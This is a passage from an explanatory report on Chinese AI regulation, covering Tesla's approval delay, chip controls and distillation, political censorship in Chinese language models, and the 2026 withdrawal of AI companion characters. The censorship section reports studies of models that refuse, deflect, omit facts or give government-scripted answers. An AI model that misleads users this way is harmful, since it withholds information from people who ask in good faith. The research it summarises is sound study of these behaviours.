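| January 2026 | February 2026 |
| April 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| 3 December 2026 | December 2026 |

These dates show how badly Tesla predicted approval, but they are poor evidence of how long the review took, because Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, often sets targets that the company misses. It was also sometimes unclear whether the software was available in China. Zhitong Caijing reports that Tesla added China to the software's available markets in May 2026, but *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China* (Lambert, 2026) reported in August that China was missing from the company's list of 12.

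Tesla began the rollout on 4 December 2026, 21 months after the first attempt. A Tesla representative in China called the decision a "partial approval", according to Zhitong Caijing. The software now works on city streets, but it can't drive through motorway toll stations and the driver must supervise at all times. It runs only on cars with Tesla's newer hardware, and AsiaOne reports that cars built before 2023 don't qualify. Tesla expects to activate it in batches over two to six weeks. On 3 December Musk said he expected approval for Full Self-Driving later that month, so a further decision from regulators may be pending.

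Chinese regulators evidently did not object to this kind of technology itself, since BYD and several Huawei-backed brands expanded their own city-driving features while Tesla waited. Officials may have worried more about a foreign company's cameras and data than about road safety, or Tesla's software may have needed more work for Chinese roads. Public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

Tesla got partial approval in China before it had EU-wide approval, which France plans to vote for at an EU meeting on 15 December 2026. For Apple Intelligence, by contrast, China is about 20 months behind the EU.

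The delay may have reduced Tesla's sales in China, which fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while the country's electric-car market shrank by 4.7%. AsiaOne reports that rivals' driving features put pressure on Tesla's market share, but price and ageing car models could also explain Tesla's steeper decline.

### Why ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are absent

Two barriers keep the main American chatbots out of mainland China, and either would probably be enough.

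China's national firewall blocks ChatGPT and Google's services, and any company that offers a chatbot to the mainland public has to file it first. Local developers cannot easily get round these barriers by building an app on an American model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* puts apps that call an unfiled overseas model in a different category from those that can use the lighter registration route.

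The American companies also restrict access from China themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave mainland China off their lists of supported countries. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by businesses from unsupported countries such as China.

These companies refuse Chinese customers and would still do so if Beijing lifted its block. They would also need Beijing's approval if they changed their minds. As far as is publicly known, none of the three has ever applied. ChatGPT's absence is therefore poor evidence of how strict the CAC's review is.

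Foreign companies that do want to offer AI in China are better evidence. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) announced the approval of Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant in November 2025, more than two years after the Interim Measures took effect. It was the first model from a foreign company to pass in Beijing and one of the first in the country. The assistant uses a model from ByteDance's Chinese arm, Douyin. Apple chose Qwen, which is also Chinese. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that several of Samsung's flagship phones were to carry MiniCPM, from the Chinese developer ModelBest. Foreign brands can evidently pass the review, and all three of these companies turned to Chinese models.

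### Chips and distillation

The shortage of advanced chips is the main rival explanation for slow releases of frontier models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting shortage affects how Chinese developers design their models. Many use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model is active at a time, because it takes less computing power. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has enough computing power to maintain models in many sizes.

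In November 2026 several outlets reported that two important models would be late. Z.ai had moved the release of GLM-5.5 from that month to the end of the year, and new American restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, adds that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot normally takes about six months between top models, but that could grow to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These dates come from unnamed insiders, as reported by Reuters and The Information.

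The insiders described two obstacles, one of which concerns rented computing power. Chinese developers had been getting round American export controls by using American chips in other countries' data centres, and The Information reported that such chips were crucial for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. A US rule from 19 November requires a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

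The other obstacle is limited access to American models for distillation. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs lets a developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities at a much lower cost. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their defences. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot responded by switching to other American models, so the blocks have not fully stopped the practice.

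The timing suggests that the blocks on distillation delayed Z.ai first, since the rule on data centres came into force too close to its November target to explain much of the original delay. The News International attributes that delay to the blocks, and expects the new rule to cause any further slip into 2027.

Chinese review fits the facts much less well. In the same week as these reports, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 3 trillion for GLM-5.5. A regulator would have little reason to approve one and delay the other, but a shortage of computing power would affect the larger model more. The reports could still overstate the American role, since training runs also go wrong for technical reasons and employees of a late project may prefer to blame Washington.

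Losing distillation could also cause a longer delay than filing does. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that losing it entirely would leave them nine months behind the best American models, up from three to six. The extra three to six months is longer than Beijing's average filing time, and it would affect each new generation of models, not only the first launch. But this is a forecast for an extreme case, while the filing time is a reported average.

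### Can published rules speed up a release?

Hogue-Spears argues that China's system can make launches faster for companies that prepare well. The government publishes what evidence it requires, the company assembles it, and the product ships once it passes review. Hogue-Spears points to Baidu's launch 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, and contrasts China's system with the ad hoc restrictions that Washington placed on some American models in June 2026.

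Companies could launch sooner if they knew the regulatory requirements before they started building. Suppose a company needs *D* months to build its chatbot and *P* months to prepare the tests and documents, and officials need *R* months to review them. If the company learns the requirements only after it finishes building, it launches after *D* + *P* + *R* months. If it knows them from the start, it can prepare while it builds and launch after max(*D*, *P*) + *R* months. With *D* = 6, *P* = 3 and *R* = 2, knowing the requirements from the start moves the launch from month 11 to month 8.

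Without review, the company could have launched in month 6. So published requirements can speed up a release compared with unpredictable review, but not compared with no review. The comparison with unpredictable review is still useful because governments that are worried about AI may well intervene whether or not they have published a procedure.

But Baidu is a weak example of it. The 16 days are counted from the date the law took effect, not from Baidu's application, and the company had been waiting since March. China's requirements are also only partly public. A company can study the national standard in advance, but not the questions the local CAC office will ask, and several rounds of consultation can multiply *R*.

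Small companies gain less from predictability because much of the cost is fixed. A startup with ten employees needs as large a bank of test questions as Tencent does. The lighter registration route helps companies that only call an approved model. But according to AppInChina, a company needs the full filing if it runs an open-weight model itself or fine-tunes one (trains it further on its own data). Small developers often do one or the other to save money or specialise. In *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), the lawyers 朱 and 吕 warn that businesses often give too little thought to whether they may launch a product as soon as they have connected it to a model. Beijing's free help should reduce the burden, and the city says its events have reached more than 1,800 companies, but few other places have published comparable figures.

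The statistics also leave out companies that give up. If 60 of 100 applicants passed after two months and the other 40 gave up after eight, the average for successful filings would be two months, but the average for all applicants would be 4.4. Neither figure would include companies that never apply because they expect to fail or can't afford the preparation. Nobody has published a count of the products abandoned or never submitted in China, so regulation could be holding back products much more than the filing times suggest.

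### What regulation can explain

| Product | Observed delay | Likely role of Chinese regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot | 168 days from demonstration to public launch | Substantial, but Baidu was also improving the model |
| New domestic chatbots | About 2 months in Beijing; perhaps 3 to 6 elsewhere | Nearly all of the official review time; the number of abandoned products is unknown |
| Apple Intelligence | About 20 months after a Chinese-language version existed | Probably most of it, including the need for local partners |
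| Tesla's city driving | 21 months after the first attempt | Large, but technical readiness may have contributed |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Indefinite | Sufficient by itself, but so are the companies' own bans |
| GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 | Months, partly forecast | No sign of any so far |

The evidence that regulation delayed a product is strongest where a company had the product working, wanted to sell it in China and launched it soon after an approval, as Apple and Tesla did. But their waits cannot show how long a Chinese company would be delayed, because both are foreign and officials may have had political or security reasons to make them wait. For domestic companies, the most useful missing data are the dates of all applications, including failed ones.

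## How does content control change what Chinese models say?

Most Chinese models are much more likely than American ones to refuse questions about Chinese politics, or to answer them with the government's position. Some of this comes from filters on the provider's servers, which don't apply to downloaded models. The rest is in the weights, so it comes with the download, although other developers can remove at least some of it. Regulation is probably a major cause, but no study has proved this. It is also unsettled whether censorship makes the models worse at other tasks.

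### Three places where control acts

Control can start with the text a model is trained on. Developers can shape a model's answers by leaving some text out, as China's national standard requires. The state also shapes the data by spreading its own writing across the Chinese internet. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million documents (1.64%) in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large public training dataset, shared long passages with government-scripted news or articles from a Communist Party study app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of this material.

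To measure the effect, the researchers trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on additional scripted news. After training on 6,400 articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

Developers can also train a model to refuse or to give approved answers by showing it example responses, including political ones, after the first stage of training. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 3% of them, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. It answered the other 97% with a stock reply favourable to China, skipping its usual step-by-step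 reasoning. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

R1's answers may also leave out information that appears in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics, and found that the reasoning contained more words related to the topic in nearly every case. But a model's reasoning is often longer than its answer, so some of this difference might appear without any censorship.

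The last place where content is controlled is the hosted service, where software separate from the model screens prompts and answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the filters in DeepSeek's app interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Providers can also delete a whole conversation or suspend an account.

| Where control acts | What the developer does | Does it come with downloaded weights? |
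|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses which text the model learns from | Yes |
| Later training | Teaches the model to refuse or give approved answers | Yes |
| Filter around the service | Blocks or replaces prompts and answers | No |

### What a download leaves behind

The filter stays on the provider's servers, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to add their own filter. The first two kinds of control change the model's weights, so they affect every copy.

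Whether a model answers questions about company accounts can depend on the filter. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked 20 models 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports, such as what a company's revenue was. Eight of the models were Chinese, and 18 of their 23,736 attempts (0.08%) ended in a lasting refusal, while none of the other 12 models refused any question.

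Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5, from Z.ai, refused two questions about Ralph Lauren, an American fashion company whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. It also refused one about a Thai energy company for no obvious reason.

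Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 doesn't appear among the 18, because its refusals depended on how Spörer reached it. It refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own API, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer then sent the same 20 questions through an intermediary that passed them to Moonshot's servers, and Kimi answered them all. The refusals therefore came from a filter on the direct route, not from the model's weights.

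The 0.08% figure probably understates how often developers' own services refuse, since Spörer reached three of the other Chinese models only through intermediaries. On the developers' own APIs, five models refused 38 questions in total, or about 0.26% of attempts if Kimi received the full set through its developer's API. Refusals are still rare at that rate, but an analyst who needs figures for Kweichow Moutai would be refused repeatedly.

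Filters explain much less of how models respond on openly political subjects. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting various claims. Kimi K3 wrote the requested post for 88% of prompts with uncontroversial political claims, but only 24% of those with factual claims critical of China. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts in the second group. Even if K3 would have complied with all 55, a gap of about 36 percentage points would remain, presumably because of how Moonshot trained the model.

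Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship also persists when people run the model on their own computers. But the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3% of the prompts that R1 had censored. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it answered that evidence showed the camps existed.

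Researchers disagree about how easily outside developers can remove censorship from a model's weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that independent groups have altered R1 so that it no longer refuses to answer sensitive questions. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance of opinion. Both could be right, since it is probably easier to stop a model from refusing than to remove a favourable slant from everything it has learned.

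### Refusals and wrong answers

The best peer-reviewed comparison covers accuracy as well as the refusal rate, the share of questions that a model declines to answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, and repeated each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

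| Model | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0–3% | 6–10% |

The Chinese models refused far more questions than the American ones, but it is less clear whether their answers were less accurate. Two of the four Chinese models were no less accurate than the American ones, although BaiChuan had fewer chances to make errors because it refused so many questions. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

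Some of the inaccurate answers look deliberate. When the researchers asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the national firewall and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully. Others could be ordinary mistakes. One model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The developer may have removed texts about him from the training data, but models from 2023 also often invented facts about people rarely mentioned in their training data.

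A model can also give an accurate answer but omit important facts. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted crimes or achievements that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The evidence on omissions is thin. The researchers checked answers about 57 figures born in China for mentions of crimes, and at least 80% of the models mentioned crimes for only nine of them. Baidu's model also gave short answers in general, which omit more information of every kind.

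### The same request about China and elsewhere

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate political control from general caution. They first compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They gave each model 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and press censorship, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as cybercrime.

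A model that is cautious in general should refuse both kinds of request often. If Chinese models are especially cautious about politics, the gap between their refusal rates for political and non-political requests should exceed the American models' gap. The researchers therefore calculated a difference-in-differences:

(Chinese political − Chinese non-political) − (American political − American non-political)

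The difference was 18.4 percentage points, in the direction the researchers expected. But with only eight models, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated the calculation for all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese". Seventeen of them gave a result at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243). To meet the usual 5% standard, the real labels would have had to give one of the three largest results.

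The estimate also depends heavily on which models the researchers include:

| Models compared | Estimate (percentage points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | +18.4 | 0.243 |
| Without GPT-4o | +16.8 | 0.429 |
| Without GPT-4o and Gemini | −0.9 | 0.800 |
| All eight plus Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model | +13.1 | 0.389 |

This test therefore doesn't show that Chinese models in general are especially cautious about politics. It may also have been poorly suited to detecting such caution, because its political requests concerned acts such as coups and ethnic persecution, which American developers have their own reasons to make models refuse.

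The second experiment gave much clearer results. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and changed only the cities and the government between versions.

| Refusal rate, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

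Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the model and the request were the same. The use of fictional places also rules out a simple reaction to place names.

Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33% of requests to research or write something alone. Even among requests that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24% to 54% when they involved mobilising people. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also focused on organising, tolerating a lot of criticism but removing posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

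When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models deflected more often, in 23% of political answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. For example, they recommended official channels without openly refusing. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

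The study has other limits. It covers only one set of model versions. AI reviewers classified the responses, although their decisions closely matched human ones on a sample of 480. The study counts a block by a provider's filter as a refusal, so it can't show how much of the behaviour comes from the model's weights rather than the filter.

### Is regulation the cause?

It is tempting to conclude from a Chinese model's refusal that regulation caused it, but there are several other possible explanations.

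Ordinary safety training explains some refusals. Naseh and colleagues found that an American model, o3-mini-high, also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. A high refusal rate on such a set is weak evidence of censorship unless researchers remove the harmful requests or compare the results with similar requests about other countries.

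Training data can also produce pro-government answers even when no regulator has instructed the developer. American models learn from Chinese state media as well. Waight and colleagues found that widely used commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from memory. Messing, a co-author, later found higher rates in newer models. However, Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much more between American and Chinese models than between questions in English and Chinese. If training data were the whole explanation, a model's behaviour should depend mostly on the language of the question.

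Companies outside China also limit political answers. Noels and colleagues found that two Russian models had the highest refusal rates when answering in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Other models' refusal rates varied by language in less obvious ways. Claude and GPT-4o refused more in Chinese, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic. Some of these refusals may only mean that the model did not recognise the person.

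In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, American models also treated China differently, refusing 23% of requests about it and almost none about other places, perhaps because organising a protest in China is riskier for the user. The gap for Chinese models was 62 percentage points. The difference of roughly 39 points needs an explanation specific to Chinese developers, and regulation is the obvious candidate.

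The timing is weak evidence that regulation makes Chinese models refuse more. Of the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, only ChatGLM dates from before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the other three. But this is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference.

The differences between Chinese companies are harder to reconcile with a simple story about regulation. Quelle and colleagues measured how often models would write posts promoting 50 uncontroversial political claims and 50 factual claims critical of China:

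| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | −14 |

All the Chinese developers in the table face the same rules, yet GLM 5.2 treated the two groups of claims almost alike. Z.ai may train the model less strictly and rely on a filter around its own service, which the researchers could have bypassed by reaching every model through an intermediary, OpenRouter. DeepSeek's models also differ from each other. V3, released a month before R1, censored only 13% of the prompts that R1 had censored, although this exaggerates the gap because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's behaviour.

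Regulation very probably causes a large part of the political censorship in Chinese models. The rules require it, models must pass tests of it before launch, and the refusals concentrate on the subjects listed in the rules. Pan and Xu note that the CAC also announced, after a campaign in 2025, that models from companies such as 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content. But companies decide how to comply, and many probably block more than they must because a forbidden answer is riskier for them than an unnecessary refusal. No study has measured how much of the censorship the rules require.

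### Does censorship make models less capable?

No study has established whether censorship reduces a model's general capability. The best test would be to train the same large model twice, with and without political controls, and compare the two on mathematics, coding and science, but this would be very expensive.

Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples plus between zero and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers added, the model censored its replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

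| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH-500 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

The researchers concluded that the censored examples had little effect on performance. The science scores never fell, and a 3.3-point difference on AIME is only one problem. But all six versions with censored examples scored two to five points lower on MATH-500 than the version without any. The censored examples may have slightly reduced math performance, or the one uncensored version may have scored high by chance.

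As the researchers added more censored examples, the model also skipped its reasoning more often on unrelated questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its answers were not necessarily wrong, but political training could plausibly damage other abilities this way.

Evidence from full-size models suggests that content control reduces their abilities only modestly, if at all. Versions of R1 altered to remove its censorship largely kept their benchmark scores, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Removing the censorship therefore revealed no large hidden ability, though it could not restore anything DeepSeek had left out of the training data. Kimi K2.6 came third of 20 models for accuracy in Spörer's financial benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but even a strong model could have been slightly stronger without political controls.

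Censorship can make Chinese models less useful. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. Capability benchmarks would rarely detect this kind of failure.

### Users in China and abroad

People in China usually face all three kinds of control at once, because they use hosted services with filters. They also can't easily check an answer against ChatGPT or Gemini. Pan and Xu expect the harm to be greatest for people who know little about a subject and ask in good faith, since they may not realise that anything is missing. Their study tested models through APIs, so it may miss some of what happens in the apps, such as deleted conversations.

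Users who write in Chinese may also get more propaganda. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K2 Thinking against a set of Communist Party talking points. The model's answers matched about 26% of them in Chinese but 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models refuse less openly in Chinese, because a model can give the official position instead of refusing.

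Some developers may adapt their models to the audience. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at the domestic market differed from those aimed at users abroad.

Which controls foreign users encounter depends mostly on how they reach the model. Through the developer's own app or API, they may get the Chinese filter, even for questions about Nintendo's accounts. People who run the weights themselves, or use another company's copy, avoid that filter, but the model still answers as it was trained to. Asking in English doesn't reliably prevent this, since R1 gave its stock answers to English questions too. *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could also encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing it was built on a Chinese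 model.

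## Why did Chinese apps remove custom AI characters in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed custom characters from their main chatbots, apparently to avoid the risks of new Chinese rules on AI companions. The rules do not ban such characters for adults, and ByteDance still offered them in a separate app. ByteDance and Alibaba, at least, withdrew more than the rules required.

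Users could turn a general-purpose chatbot into a tutor, a role-playing character or a romantic partner, with a name, a fixed personality and its own way of speaking, as Chen describes in *Are we human?* (2026). Chinese apps called these characters "agents", but China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes them from AI agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking.

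### What the rules on companions say

The CAC and four other agencies, including the NDRC and the police ministry, issued the Interim Measures for AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services (the companion rules) on 10 April 2026. The companion rules took effect on 15 July, and the 2023 rules on generative AI still apply to the same products.

The companion rules cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "sustained emotional interaction". Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions: customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research. These services are excluded only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, and the rules don't define how long or emotional a conversation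 must be to count.

The CAC had published a draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, on 27 December 2025. The final text is milder in most respects but stricter about romance for minors.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a humanlike service | Only sustained emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for under-18s; parental consent for other humanlike services for under-14s |
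| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and risk warnings only |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must intervene, for example by offering help |
| Training on users' conversations | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Chat history | Users can delete it; guardians can have a minor's history deleted | Users can copy or delete it |
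| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

Two of the changes address objections that Geopolitechs raised in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Geopolitechs warned that the consent requirement would make conversations almost impossible to use for training, and that a parent could erase years of a 16-year-old's chats by sending an email.

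Under both versions, providers must not design their products to cause addiction or replace social contact. Under the final text, they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up to anyone who seems dependent, and let users leave without the character trying to keep them talking. In a crisis, they must also contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending.

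A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before it launches a companion service or adds such a feature to an existing one. It must submit another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages and hours of use, how the provider recognises a crisis, and how it handles complaints.

### The withdrawals

| Date in 2026 | Event |
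|---|---|
| 26 June | Shanghai's internet regulator announces the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant "agents" |
| 30 June | Tencent removes the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao |
| 3 July | ByteDance's Doubao tells users that its characters will go offline |
| 4 July | Alibaba's Qwen sends a similar notice |
| 10 July | Qwen's date for disabling humanlike and user-created characters |
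| 15 July | The companion rules take effect; Doubao and Qwen close the rest of the feature |
| 15 October | Doubao's date for ending access to the old data |

*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) gives the Shanghai figure, and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* gives the date of Tencent's removal. The shutdown was less orderly than the notices suggested. According to *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026), *Beijing News* reporters could still open recommended characters in both apps on the afternoon of 15 July, although Doubao no longer let them create one. Doubao's character tab had disappeared by the evening.

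Many users were most upset about losing their conversations. Doubao advised them to take screenshots or export text, but offered no way to save everything at once. The *Economic Observer*'s *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) describes a user who expected to have tens of thousands of messages to select one by one. Doubao users could move some settings to ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, but not the character's memory of past conversations. Qwen users were to lose both their settings and their chats at the shutdown.

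The companion rules did little to help users save their chats before the features closed. They require providers to let users copy their chat history, but not to offer a bulk download, and this duty took effect on the day the features closed. Providers must also announce a shutdown in advance, but the rules set no minimum notice period, and Doubao gave 12 days' notice.

On 14 July, an 18-year-old user was still transferring records of chats with an AI character. The user told Times Finance's *AI情感陪伴迎“强监管”* (2026) that the character had taught them that love could resist nothingness, and that it was now about to become nothingness. Other users asked to pay to keep the service. Ma and Zhang report that opinion on the social network Weibo was divided, and that some people saw the shutdown as a sensible business decision.

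### Did the rules require it?

The regulation did not require ByteDance or Alibaba to remove the whole feature. No article bans user-made characters for adults, according to a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 6 even encourages companionship for older people. In Doubao's shutdown notice, ByteDance told users they could create new characters in Maoxiang, so it evidently did not think custom characters were illegal.

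The companies also removed characters for language practice and writing exercises, which the rules normally do not cover. A ByteDance employee told the *Economic Observer* that the companion rules were the direct reason Doubao removed its custom characters, and that the company could not review so many user-made characters in advance. Some users had turned characters meant for speaking practice into romantic partners. The exclusion for education does not apply to sustained emotional interaction, so ByteDance could not exempt a character just by calling it a tutor.

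Doubao had 345 million monthly users and Qwen had 166 million. If one in 10,000 Doubao users had started a romance with a character presented as a tutor, ByteDance would have had to find 34,500 such relationships, some probably involving minors.

The highest fine is about $30,000, which can hardly have worried ByteDance. But regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a service to stop, and app stores can remove an app that breaks the rules. These measures could hurt the whole Doubao chatbot if the characters are inside it, but would mostly hurt the companion business if the characters are in a separate app. He Qianggao, a lawyer interviewed by the *Economic Observer*, called this physical separation the cleanest solution available.

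Money probably mattered too. Doubao's characters were free to use, and chats became more expensive to run as models began to handle more than text. One industry commentator told Ma and Zhang that the companies may have wanted to spend less on a business with limited prospects. MiniMax, by contrast, earned about 35% of its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 from its companion apps Xingye and Talkie, and planned no major changes. The rules seem to have raised the cost of a feature that was valuable to MiniMax but not to ByteDance or Alibaba.

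Commercial motives alone can't explain why three rivals acted within 16 days, just as the rules were taking effect. Qwen's notice also used the rules' term, "humanlike interactive". Officials may also have pressed the companies privately. Shanghai's mass removal shows that at least one regulator was already acting against custom characters.

In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's burden would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. Regulators then chose a narrower scope, but companies still removed the tutors. As with political questions, the limit was still unclear, so companies had good reason to stay well within it unless going near it was profitable.

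Some Chinese experts did not think the rules were meant to end custom characters. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute, told *Science and Technology Daily* (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, 2026) that the rules were guardrails rather than a brake. Huang expected platforms to keep offering custom characters but review them before publication.

### Where the characters went

Companion apps stayed open and competed for the displaced users. *Beijing Daily*'s *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) names Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao among the most discussed alternatives. ByteDance's feature therefore remained available in another form, while Qwen closed its own without offering users a way to move, according to Huxiu's *别想用软色情做智能体的跳板* (2026).

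These apps were much smaller than the chatbots. In May, Maoxiang had about 257,000 daily users and Xingye about 301,000. They also press users harder to pay. One Doubao user who tried Maoxiang found that chats stopped after 15 to 20 minutes, when the app's "energy" ran out. The user could wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. A *Beijing Daily* reporter using Xingye got an offer to unlock a new character's secret file for about 4 yuan after a little over ten exchanges with it.

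Some apps became stricter about age. EVE and MoMood began requiring proof of identity, and EVE admitted only adults. Xingye's mode for minors required a guardian's name, identity number and phone number, offered few characters and blocked logins from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. But the reporters found that some mainstream apps still did not require identity checks, and teenagers were discussing online how to use their parents' identity cards. Some labels identifying a character as AI were in pale grey text that was almost invisible against the picture.

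### The case for the rules

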